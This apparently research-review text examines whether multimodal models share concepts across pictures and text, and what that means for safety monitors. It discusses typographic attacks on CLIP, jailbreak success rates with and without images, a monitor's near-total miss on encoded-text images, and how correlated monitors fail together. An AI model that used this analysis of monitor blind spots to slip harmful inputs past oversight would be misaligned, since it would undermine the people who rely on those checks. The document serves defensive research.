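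To test how often such attacks work, Goh and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and wrote the same text over each one in eight fixed places. This changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the text changed CLIP's top choice from another class to the intended one. Without the added text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

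| Text added | Intended class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4 |

The best attacks worked on 97% of the photographs. In one example, the word "pizza" cut the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7%. The attacks used words chosen because they worked well, so a random word would probably do worse.

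However, the researchers found the words for three of the four attacks in the table by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. For example, a neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". CLIP also seems to have connected the word "meow" with cats. The word is not the name of a breed, so CLIP can't have got from it to "Siamese cat" by matching the letters with the label.

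OpenAI attributes the weakness to abstraction. It describes CLIP's top layers as organising images into a loose collection of ideas, and says that neurons which generalise across the literal and the iconic "may be a double-edged sword". Suppose a classifier takes its score for "piggy bank" from a finance neuron and its score for "poodle" from a dog neuron. A photograph of a poodle scores 0 for finance and 4 for dogs, so the classifier chooses "poodle". Adding dollar signs to the photograph raises the finance score to 6, and the classifier chooses "piggy bank", because nothing in the score shows whether a piggy bank or dollar signs produced it. The same loss of detail allows one detector to cover a concept in pictures, text and symbols.

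Goh and colleagues say that these attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. In support, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all the CLIP models it tested were much more vulnerable to written labels than standard image classifiers were. But standard classifiers can't read, so the comparison suggests only that a model has to read to be vulnerable. The vulnerability could come from either the shared concept or how much weight the model gives to words.

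CLIP's limits also fit this explanation. Goh and colleagues found that the versions they studied could recognise Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script, but found no cases where CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. If shared concepts are responsible, a Chinese label on an apple should have had little effect beyond suggesting China.

People have a milder version of the same problem. In the Stroop effect, they take longer and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. When the researchers had CLIP classify words like these by colour, it couldn't slow down for hard cases as people do, and its error rate was very high.

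### Typographic attacks on newer models

The 2021 rates probably overstate how easily a typical label misleads a typical model. In *SCAM* (2025), a test built from photographs of objects with misleading notes attached, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points in joint embedding models such as CLIP and SigLIP. Notes added by computer had much the same effect as real ones. Versions of CLIP built on the newer vision transformer design were more resistant than the older convolutional kind that Goh and colleagues had attacked. Larger models were not noticeably more resistant than smaller ones.

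The added content can mislead a model without naming the wrong answer. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* describes attacks that use unrelated words and graphic symbols, similar to the "$$$" that misled CLIP. These attacks carried over to other models with up to 90% effectiveness, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. The paper attributes their success to the large amount of branding in web training data. Some may therefore depend more on accidental associations, such as a logo that often appears beside a product, than on a concept that the word and the object share.

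*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) separated the effects of added text's meaning and appearance on models that answer questions about pictures. It tested two fairly small open models on 600 pictures. They answered 88.9% of questions correctly on the original pictures and 57.1% after misleading text was added. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while changing or removing what it said raised accuracy to 86.6%. The models were evidently responding to the meaning of the words, as the argument from shared concepts predicts. But the result does not show that a word and an object activate the same features, because a system that transcribed the words with separate software and passed them to a language model could make the same mistakes.

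Lu and colleagues also found that text has most influence when it is relevant to the question. On 1,810 pictures, accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower with relevant text that didn't fit the picture than with relevant text that did. Whether irrelevant text fitted the picture made little difference. This could be a particular problem for safety monitors. To write relevant text, an attacker has to guess what users will ask a general assistant, but a monitor always answers the same question, which is whether the input is harmful. Lu and colleagues did not test monitors, so the size of the problem is unknown.

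Their defence uses the same finding. It locates text in the picture that might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the picture, each with different irrelevant words in place of that text. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the defence accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's original answer, which protects answers that depend on text such as a road sign or a chart label. On four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the defence corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused. It spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

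Other defences work inside the model. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. *Dyslexify*, a 2026 study, traces typographic attacks on CLIP to certain heads in the second half of the image encoder. These heads carry information about written words to the position where the encoder collects its summary of the picture. Switching them off improved performance by up to 22.06% on one set of pictures with misleading text, without retraining.

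Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, look for such heads by testing random directions in each head's output. Suppose a head gives patch j of a picture a share Aⱼ of its attention, and the patch contributes Vⱼ along the direction under test. The head's output along that direction is F = A₁V₁ + A₂V₂ + … . To find how much a patch matters, they calculate how fast F grows as the head's raw attention score for the patch, sⱼ, increases:

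∂F/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F).

For instance, a head might split its attention equally between a patch showing a cat and a patch showing the word "goose", with contributions of 0 and 4. F is then 2. The cat patch gets 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, and the word patch gets 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1. If the high values keep falling on written words, the head probably responds to text. Reducing the influence of these heads improved CLIP's classification of mislabelled objects more than earlier defences did. Switching off such heads in the image encoders of several conversational models also helped those models answer questions about pictures with misleading text.

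These results suggest that much of the problem comes from how written words activate the shared concept. After the intervention, CLIP can still represent cats and geese, but a written word has less effect on which one it represents. Shared concepts make it possible for a written word to override the picture, but engineers can reduce how often this happens.

Switching off the heads that read text has a serious drawback for oversight, because a moderation system built on CLIP would miss more threats written in pictures. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025), an earlier version of the *Dyslexify* study, lists content moderation among CLIP's uses. An engineer could run the encoder both with and without the text-reading heads and flag a picture if either version detected harm. That should make it harder to hide a harmful picture behind a harmless label, but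 it would probably also cause more false alarms.

### The weakest surface

An attacker has no need to override anything if one surface is unguarded. OMNIGUARD, the classifier that detects harm from a model's activations, shows how much an average can hide. Verma and colleagues tested it on five sets of pictures that contained harmful requests in disguised text. It caught every item in two of the sets, 99.6% and 98.8% in two others, and 0.4% in the last, where the text was in an encoded form. The average is

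(100 + 100 + 99.6 + 98.8 + 0.4) / 5 = 79.76%.

The protection this gives depends on what attackers know. If a fraction pₛ of attacks use surface s and the monitor catches a fraction dₛ of those, it catches the sum of pₛdₛ over all surfaces. If attackers used the five disguises equally often, the monitor would catch about 80% of attacks. If all attackers knew about the gap and used it, the monitor would catch 0.4%. If half of them did and the rest used the five disguises equally often, it would catch about 40%.

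Attackers could also find the gap by trial and error. Someone who tried each of the five disguises once would almost certainly get a request through, but also trigger the monitor on the other four. If the service suspended accounts at the first flag, an attacker who picked a disguise at random would succeed only about one time in five before losing the account. A monitor with a large gap can therefore still be useful against people who don't know where the gap is, though it offers much less protection once somebody publishes the weakness.

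The 0.4% may overstate the danger in this test. OMNIGUARD used activations from Molmo-7B, a fairly small model, and Verma and colleagues warn that the classifier may miss harm in input that the underlying model doesn't understand. If Molmo could not decode the text, it could not have given a useful answer to the request either. A more capable model might decode it, but a probe on that model would then have a better chance of detecting the harm. The kinds of input that matter most are those that a model understands but its monitor misses, and detection rates alone do not identify them.

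The calculation is an argument against having many surfaces, whether or not they share concepts. Five separate monitors with the same detection rates would leave the same gap. Sharing might make gaps less common. OMNIGUARD worked fairly well in languages that were missing from its training data, whereas a company using separate monitors would have to think of every surface in advance.

A second monitor of a different kind would have closed this gap. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate guard model, caught 98.8% of the encoded set. A system that flagged a picture whenever either monitor did would have caught at least 98.8% of every set. It would also raise extra false alarms, because it would flag every harmless picture that either monitor wrongly flagged. These sets contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure how many.

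### Attacks with and without pictures

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared image attacks with text-only attacks on the safeguards of eight models and found that images gave attackers no advantage. Attacks with images succeeded 31% of the time overall, and attacks with text alone succeeded 35% of the time.

Twenty-six red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts included an image, and each of these had a text-only equivalent that used the same strategy. The researchers gave the prompts to four models in the first phase and to later models from the same four companies in the second. Each phase produced 2,904 responses.

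Annotators gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written each response or whether the prompt had included an image. The success rate is how often a model produced any harmful content. The table lists each company's earlier model first.

| Model | With images (%) | Text alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5 | 12 |
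| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 | 20 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61 | 63 |
| Pixtral Large | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen Omni | 35 | 33 |

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had already reported the first phase. They expected images to make attacks more successful, but text-only attacks were slightly more successful overall, with Qwen VL Plus the exception. In the second phase, the two kinds of attack differed by at most two points for every model except Pixtral Large, which was more vulnerable to text. The 2026 paper gives some different first-phase rates in its discussion, but the rates in its table are close to those in the 2025 paper.

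Results differed much more between companies than between images and text. Pixtral 12B produced harmful content about seven times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5. Some of that gap is due to refusals, since the Claude models had the highest refusal rates in both phases.

The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is more worrying than the averages. The success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%, while that of attacks with text alone fell from 30% to 26%. A company that tested only text would have concluded that the newer model was slightly safer. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which may account for part of the rise. They could see only the models' outputs, so they could not trace the change to a particular part of the training.

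The similar overall rates are weaker evidence about pictures than they appear, because in 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the image was harmless and the harmful content was in the accompanying text. A text monitor could in principle have caught those. The other 152 had the harmful content in the image, either as written words or as a harmful picture. Comparing just those 152 with their text equivalents would better test whether images are a weak point.

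Overall success rates, such as 35% for text requests and 31% for requests with an image, also can't show how much an attacker gains from having both options. If the same requests tend to succeed both ways, an attacker gains almost nothing from being able to use images. If different requests succeed each way, an attacker who tries both could succeed with as many as 66 of 100 requests.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) also found text at least as effective as images. Harmful requests written into images worked less often than ordinary text on GPT-4o (8% against 36%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (22% against 47%). Across four models, however, the image requests worked more often when the image and text embeddings were closer together, which gives some support to the idea that shared concepts matter. Legibility could explain much of that relationship, since an image that is hard to read will usually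 have an embedding far from the text's and also fail as an attack.

The red-teaming study covered single requests that people wrote in American English. It did not test more technical methods, such as deliberately altering images, which other researchers have shown can change a model's behaviour. Attacks that combine surfaces can also be more dangerous. Ford and colleagues point to earlier research in which harmful text succeeded much more often when it was written into an image in a language with little training data. However, the red-teaming results give little reason to think that images are generally easier to exploit than text for the attacks that ordinary users are likely to try.

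### One direction for every surface

Two monitors on the same input can share a single point of failure. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both rely on the same direction, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. A safety case that assumed independence would then understate the rate of missed attacks by a factor of ten.

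The concern is weaker when each monitor covers a different kind of input. An attacker who faces one monitor for text and another for pictures has to defeat only one of them, so separate monitors do not make the attacker do more work. They do help the company respond. If someone finds a way past the picture monitor, the company can stop accepting pictures while it repairs the fault. If both monitors relied on a shared direction, the attacker might be able to adapt the same method to text.

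People who optimise their inputs against an activation monitor can evade it. It is much less clear whether evasion on one surface carries over to another. The results for OMNIGUARD don't show whether it does, because Verma and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, with no attacks adapted to the classifier's responses.

Work on CLIP partly supports this concern. Goh and colleagues examined neurons that respond to objects and learned which written words would change a classification, so knowing about a shared representation did help them attack the model. But the three attacks they found this way succeeded between 36% and 95% of the time. Activating a shared neuron often wasn't enough to change the classification, presumably because other neurons also contributed to it. A monitor that relied on one direction would lack the protection that those other neurons provide.

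Monitors may also fail together because they were trained on the same examples. Verma and colleagues trained another monitor, VLMGuard, on the same examples as OMNIGUARD, and it caught only 0.2% of the encoded pictures. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which had different training, caught nearly all of them. Gaps in the shared training data could explain the joint failure as well as a shared concept could. Using separate directions for text and pictures would not help much if both monitors had learned from the same incomplete set of attacks.

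This makes it important to combine a shared probe with something that works differently, such as the guard model that Cunningham and colleagues paired with their probe. An attacker would then have to find an input that both miss.

A probe that reads a shared direction may also be easier to repair. If attackers evade it with pictures, engineers can retrain it on those pictures, and the new version may resist the same method in text or speech. With separate monitors, they would have to find and fix each weakness separately. Both attacks and repairs carry over more when the model represents the concept similarly across formats. If pictures and sentences activate somewhat different directions, a method that hides harm in one may fail in the other, and a repair for one may not protect the other.

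## The case that the sharing is only partial

The evidence that models often represent a concept differently in pictures and text comes mainly from joint embedding models such as CLIP. In these models, the vectors for a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" are quite far apart, even though the models learn by matching pictures with captions.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.82, which is large given that every CLIP vector has a length of 1. They found similar gaps in models that match text with videos or medical images.

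The gap between picture and text vectors exists before training begins. A network with random weights produces output vectors that all point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. A joint embedding model has two encoders with different random weights, so it starts with two separate cones. Training only compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Moving every picture away from every caption by the same amount would not change that comparison, so training does little to bring the cones together.

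The gap is also very uniform. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that the distance between a picture and its caption hardly varies between pairs, so a constant vector approximates the gap well. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes each CLIP vector as the average for its modality plus a part that depends on the concept. When pictures are scored along the same text direction, the image average adds the same amount to every score. This cannot change which picture scores highest, but it can move all the pictures above or below a threshold chosen for text.

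If the gap were only a constant, engineers could line up pictures with text by subtracting it, but attempts to reduce the gap have had mixed results. *TowerBridge* (2026) found that removing the two directions most closely tied to the gap and to the average that both modalities share made every tested model worse at matching pictures with captions. The average drop was 48.6 points on a scale that adds up several recall percentages. Shrinking a larger set of directions by 10% improved the score by 12.5 points. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) points out that bringing pictures and text closer on average can still put the wrong caption first when CLIP classifies a picture. The directions that separate pictures from text evidently carry other information too.

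### One concept, two features

Sparse autoencoders show the separation at the level of concepts. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on image and text vectors from four models, including CLIP. For each feature, they calculated the share of its total activation that came from images. A feature that responded equally to both would score 0.5, but most features scored close to 0 or 1. The features that responded to both were mostly ones the autoencoder rarely used. A concept such as surfboards typically had one feature for pictures and others for captions.

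Two separate features can still have similar directions. When the researchers used each feature's direction to tell images from text, many directions did little better than guessing. They attribute this to the autoencoder's cut-off. Suppose a caption about surfboards scores 0.6 along a feature's direction, a picture of a surfboard scores 0.45, and the feature activates only above 0.5. The feature then responds only to the text, even though its direction represents surfboards in both. A monitor that used the direction with a lower cut-off could detect both.

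*The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding, but it is weak evidence that most CLIP features are shared. It describes most features as responding to both images and text, and it puts a feature in this group if its balance between the two is within one standard deviation of the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of features would meet that test however far the average leaned towards text.

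### The same concept in different directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the directions themselves often differ. They write the vector x for an image and the vector y for its caption as

x = Φz and y = Ψz.

Here z lists how strongly each concept is present, for example 1 for baseball and 0 for everything else. Φ contains the direction of each concept in images, and Ψ contains its direction in text. The picture and caption have the same concept strengths, but the model may represent them along different directions. Earlier methods for finding shared features in effect assumed that the directions were the same.

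A difference between a concept's text and image directions would explain why an autoencoder splits the concept into two features. Suppose the text direction for baseball is (1, 0) and the image direction is (0.58, 0.81). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.58. An autoencoder with room for two features can use one for each direction and reconstruct both vectors exactly. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't reward using one feature for both directions.

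If it has to use one feature for both, the best single direction lies halfway between them, at about (0.89, 0.46). The closest it can then get to the text vector (1, 0) is (0.79, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.21. The error for the image vector is the same. Lee and colleagues prove that for two directions with cosine similarity ρ, the error from merging is (1 − ρ)/2 times the average squared strength of the concept, so it disappears only when the directions are identical.

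An autoencoder with too few features has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge the closest ones. These may belong to different concepts, such as two sports in pictures, so reducing the number of features is not a reliable way to find shared concepts.

The researchers trained separate autoencoders on image and text vectors from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They matched image features with text features that tended to activate on the same picture-caption pairs, then calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between their directions. Features that activated together more consistently were closer, but even those with a correlation of 0.8 or more were usually some distance apart. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results. In CLIP, two features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which gives the similarity of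 0.58 in the example. Two features for policemen were 0.50 apart.

Some of that distance may come from the autoencoders. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same data with different random starting points. The average similarity between their dictionaries was only 0.16, though it rose to 0.92 for the 512 most-used features. Two autoencoders trained on the same images would therefore learn different directions for rare concepts, even though the model's directions were identical. Comparing the image-text distances with distances between two image autoencoders would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

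Lee and colleagues also prove that if pictures and captions have different vectors, at least one concept must have different directions in the two. The proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same concepts and nothing else. A constant added to every picture's vector would produce a gap between pictures and captions without changing any concept's direction, and so would details that captions leave out, such as the colour of the grass at a baseball game. The measured distances are better evidence of different directions than the gap is, particularly since the autoencoders included constant terms that could absorb an offset.

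Their tentative explanation for the differences is that rare concepts end up less well aligned, because training increases the similarity between representations of matching pictures and captions, and frequent concepts contribute most to that similarity. This matters for safety because many of the concepts a safety monitor looks for, such as the equipment for making a weapon, are probably rare in captioned photographs.

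### Rotation and offset in a monitor

A monitor trained on text can fail on pictures in two ways. The concept's direction may differ between text and pictures (a rotation), or the monitor's score may shift by the same amount for every picture (an offset). Both can produce the same error, but they need different repairs.

Suppose a probe measures a harmful concept along its text direction and flags anything that scores above 0.7. Suppose also that the concept's picture direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its text direction, as baseball's does. A text in which the concept has strength 1 scores 1.0, but an equally strong picture scores 0.58, so the probe misses it. The picture would need a strength of about 1.21 to reach the threshold.

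With an offset b as well, a picture in which the concept has strength z scores

score = 0.58z + b.

All pictures share a constant vector, and the offset is that vector's component along the probe's direction. The offset can be positive, negative or zero, so the same modality gap can raise one probe's scores and lower another's. The table shows the scores for a harmful picture (z = 1) and a harmless one (z = 0).

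| Offset | Harmful picture | Harmless picture | Result with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.28 | −0.30 | Misses the harmful picture |
| 0 | 0.58 | 0 | Misses the harmful picture |
| +0.3 | 0.88 | 0.30 | Classifies both correctly |
| +0.8 | 1.38 | 0.80 | Flags both |

With an offset of 0.3, the probe gets both pictures right by luck. The rotation remains and could cause misses again if the monitor were moved to a model with a different offset. An offset can also cause a miss by itself. If the directions matched but every picture's score dropped by 0.4, the harmful picture would score 0.6, almost the same as with rotation alone. The harmless pictures would distinguish the two cases, because their average would be −0.4 instead of 0.

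An offset between picture and text scores is easy to correct. Engineers can run ordinary pictures and text through the model, with no harmful examples, and subtract the difference between their average scores from each picture's score. The offset shifts harmful and harmless pictures equally, so it does not make them harder to tell apart.

Rotation does make harmful and harmless pictures harder to tell apart. The average scores for harmful and harmless inputs are 1.0 apart in text but only 0.58 apart in pictures. If other content in the input moves scores up or down by as much as 0.35, harmful texts still score at least 0.65 and harmless texts at most 0.35, so any threshold between those values works. Harmful pictures, however, can score as low as 0.23 while harmless ones can reach 0.35, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The monitor needs a direction learned from pictures, or one that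 works reasonably well for both pictures and text. The direction halfway between the text and picture directions would score 0.89 on both the harmful text and the harmful picture.

The merged feature might therefore make a better detector than either of the separate ones, even though it reconstructs both vectors less accurately. Lee and colleagues are right that merging loses information, but a monitor needs only enough information to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, not enough to reconstruct the model's activations.

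### Shared features that ordinary training misses

Other researchers attribute much of the split to how people train sparse autoencoders. In *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) prove that if pictures and captions have positively correlated vectors, any completely split dictionary can be extended into one where each picture shares features with its caption. However, the proof allows one new feature for each pair, and a dictionary that gained a million features to cover a million photographs would be of little use for finding general concepts.

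Their experiments are more persuasive. They added a penalty that is lower when a picture and its caption use the same features. For each feature, the penalty is √(a² + b²), where a is its strength on the picture and b its strength on the caption. If the picture and caption each activate a different feature with strength 1, the total is 2. If both activate the same feature with strength 1, it is √2, or about 1.41. During training, they also hid the same random set of features from both, so that only the same remaining features could represent the picture and the caption.

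The modified autoencoder produced many more features that responded to both pictures and text. The researchers classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the features active on each picture with those active on the class names. Accuracy was 30.3% with an ordinary autoencoder and 37.3% with the modified one. CLIP's original vectors reached 68.6%, so both autoencoders lost much of CLIP's correspondence between pictures and text. In a model that matches music with text, accuracy at identifying genres rose from 37.6% to 67.2%, close to the 71.0% for the original vectors.

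In tests on CLIP, Lee and colleagues found that the penalty raised the reconstruction error from 0.090 to 0.105. They got a lower error, 0.089, by training separate autoencoders for pictures and text and then matching features that activated together. This method also ranked a correct caption first for 16.0% of pictures, compared with 7.1% for the penalty. On ImageNet the penalty did slightly better, with 26.6% against 25.1%. Separate directions that engineers match afterwards can therefore serve some of the same purposes as shared ones.

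*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a shared core. The researchers assume that a shared concept should be equally active on average in pictures and text, and they add a small reward for using the same features on matching pairs. Across six models, most of the features responded to both pictures and text. A few very active ones responded to only one, and these behaved much like constants. When the researchers removed all the single-modality features, the gap between picture and text embeddings nearly closed, and five of the models matched pictures with captions almost as well as before. The smaller CLIP model lost noticeably more accuracy.

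They also checked that the reward does not produce false shared features. In artificial data where the image and text directions differed, autoencoders with and without the reward recovered the true features equally well, with a matching accuracy of about 0.82. Where the directions were identical, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.29 and the modified one scored 0.52. An ordinary autoencoder can therefore learn separate image and text features for a concept that the model represents identically, so separate features alone are poor evidence of rotation.

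The size of the reward also matters. In a simplified case with one concept, Lee and colleagues calculate that such a reward merges two directions only if its weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For the baseball directions, the weight would need to be at least 0.53. Dhimoïla and colleagues used weights of about 0.0001, which should merge only directions that are almost identical. The comparison is rough because the studies used different kinds of autoencoder, but it suggests that many of the shared features reflect real agreement between pictures and text.

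The abstract's claim that shared features account for all the alignment is probably too strong. By one of the paper's measures, shared features accounted for about four times as much alignment as single-modality features in CLIP, but only about 1.5 times as much in SigLIP2. The dictionaries also left between 11% and 26% of the variation in the vectors unexplained, so they could have missed differences in direction. Most likely, some concepts are nearly identical in both modalities and others are substantially rotated. Nobody has yet shown which group harmful concepts belong to.

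### Consequences for monitors and attackers

If rotation is common, it weakens the case for using one text-trained probe to monitor every kind of input. The main danger is that the model may detect a concept in pictures more reliably than the probe does. During training, a model's later layers can learn to use both the image direction and the text direction for a concept. The model could then respond fully to a harmful picture that scores only 0.58 on the probe.

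Rotation also makes some attacks harder to reuse. If an attacker finds a change that lowers an input's score by 1 along the text direction, the same change to a picture's activations would lower its score along the image direction by only 0.58. Separate probes for pictures and text would then fail together less often than they would in the worst case for shared concepts.

If there is a large shared core, engineers could build a monitor from its features and leave out those that mostly distinguish pictures from text. This should reduce offsets and let one detector cover both modalities, but it would also bring back the risk of a single point of failure.

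In both cases, engineers need data from both modalities to find out which concepts carry over. All three methods for finding or matching shared features used pairs of pictures and captions. Captioned photographs are plentiful, so this requirement is easy to meet for common concepts. But it gives engineers less reason to expect that a detector built only from text will work on inputs nobody prepared it for.

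### Language models with vision

Lee and colleagues and Dhimoïla and colleagues both caution that they tested only models with separate image and text encoders. Most conversational systems process image and text tokens in the same layers, which may or may not bring them together. These systems also learn to generate text instead of matching pictures with captions. A distance of 0.42 in CLIP therefore does not estimate the distance in a chatbot. Experiments on emotion vectors and refusal test such models more directly.

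The mismatch seems to be largest in the early layers. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how accurately autoencoders trained on text could reconstruct image tokens. In a model built on Gemma 2, image tokens fit the text features only in deeper layers, and in one built on LLaMA, they did not fit them at any layer. Adding a constraint based on the text features during the model's training made image tokens fit from the first layer, so developers may be able to increase sharing deliberately.

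*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started with text features and continued training them on activations from vision-language models. In early layers, features trained on image tokens rotated further from their original directions than features trained only on text tokens. The paper attributes this to the projector, whose output differs from the activations that the language model normally produces for text. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that image tokens change little from layer to layer while text tokens change continuously, and that the models use visual information late. A probe on the text tokens that follow a picture might therefore detect what the model has taken from the picture more reliably than a probe on the image tokens.

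Counts of shared features in these models are low but uncertain. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined 5,000 features from a late layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They labelled 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. They assigned these labels by having another model describe the images and the texts that activated each feature most, then checking whether the two descriptions were similar enough. Only 249 features had descriptions for both. A looser similarity standard would have made 223 of these multimodal, and a stricter one 23. Because the labels depend on the descriptions, a feature labelled textual may also respond to pictures.

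*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) tested whether training sparse autoencoders better finds more shared concepts in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers grouped image patches that probably belonged to the same object into regions, then encouraged each feature to cover one region instead of scattered patches. Although this applied only to images, it also increased the share of features whose image and text descriptions agreed, by 4.3% in layer 5. The number of shared concepts found therefore depends on the training method in language models with vision too, but the improvement is much smaller than those reported for CLIP. The method was mainly meant to clean up visual features, so one that rewarded sharing directly might find more shared concepts.

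## Does a direction learned in one modality work in another?

A direction learned from text often steers what a model does with pictures, but it is much less reliable for detecting what a picture contains. To test this, researchers learn a direction from one modality and apply it to another without further training. A probe trained on sentences that classified photographs equally well would support the first position. A sharp fall in accuracy would fit the third better.

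Harmful requests are an awkward first test, because a probe may only be detecting the model's decision to refuse. Emotions, colours, sizes and plain facts avoid this problem.

### Reading emotions in text, speech and pictures

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three omni-modal models (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5), which take text, audio and images. They collected 25 examples of each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) in each modality, or 375 in total. They trained a linear probe on one modality, then used it to classify the emotions in another, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

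In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes beat chance in all six transfers between modalities. Transfer to text worked best, with an accuracy of 56.8% from images and 55.8% from audio, but the same kind of probe exceeded 90% when trained and tested on the same modality. Transfer from text to images, which matters most for a monitor trained on text, was weaker. The samples were also small. With 125 texts to classify, an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

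Before training each probe, the researchers whitened the activations, because a few directions in activation space vary far more than the rest and may have little to do with emotion. Suppose one number in an activation ranges over hundreds and reflects the length of the input, while another ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how happy it is. A classifier that picks the emotion with the nearest average activation will in effect ignore happiness. Whitening subtracts the average, rescales the numbers so that all vary by the same amount, and removes correlations so that numbers that rise and fall together don't count twice. A nearest-average classifier was right 24% to 40% of the time without whitening and more than 90% of the time with it.

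Whitening may also explain part of the loss in transfer, because Wang and colleagues fitted it to the source modality and kept it for the target. For a probe f trained on pictures, the prediction for a text with activation h is

f(W(h − μ)),

where μ is the average activation for pictures and W is the rescaling learned from pictures. If texts have a different average, subtracting μ leaves an offset in their scores, which could favour one emotion whatever the text says. W can cause trouble too. If pictures vary by only 0.1 along some direction, whitening multiplies it by 10. Texts that vary by 2 along the same direction then vary by 20, which may swamp everything else. Subtracting the average text instead might recover some accuracy. The 56% therefore measures how well an unadjusted probe works, and the model may share more than that figure suggests.

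Probes also lose accuracy on new datasets in the same modality. To estimate this loss, the researchers compared two collections of emotional text, ISEAR and DailyDialog. Accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points when the collection changed and by a further 26.1 when the modality changed. The change of dataset could therefore account for more than a third of the total loss. But one pair of text collections is weak evidence for that split, since another pair might differ much more or much less.

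Coarser distinctions seemed to transfer better. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are). Joy is pleasant and energetic, calm is pleasant and quiet, and sadness is unpleasant and quiet. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and energetic. After transfer, accuracy was 85.3% for valence and 69.6% for arousal, compared with 55.8% for the five emotions.

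These tasks are probably not equally hard. If each axis is a choice between high and low, guessing would score 50%. The valence score would then be 71% of the way from chance to a perfect score, compared with 39% for arousal and 45% for the five emotions. By this measure, only valence clearly transfers better than the full set of emotions.

Removing both the valence and arousal axes from the activations gives stronger evidence. It cut accuracy on five emotions to 17.6%, slightly below chance, so the probes evidently transferred little else about emotion. That would make anger and fear hard to tell apart. A safety probe with the same weakness might detect that a picture is alarming but confuse a threat with a news photograph. However, the pattern held only partly in Phi-4, and five emotions are a small sample of the concepts a monitor might need.

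### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Engineers often choose which layer to steer by training a probe on each one and picking the layer where the probe is most accurate. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes transferred to text were most accurate at layer 27. Wang and colleagues added a joy direction at that layer while the model answered neutral prompts, and a separate classifier rated the answers. The average probability of joy rose by 0.02, the same as for a random direction. Adding joy directions at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55.

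The 26-fold gap reflects both which layers were steered and how many, because it compares one layer with four. Steering layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times as much as steering layer 27. Steering four layers instead of one multiplied the rise by another 3.6. Both ratios are rough, since the rise at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero and the uncertainty range for layer 18 just includes zero. In a larger test, with 100 answers per setting, steering layer 18 raised the probability by 0.19.

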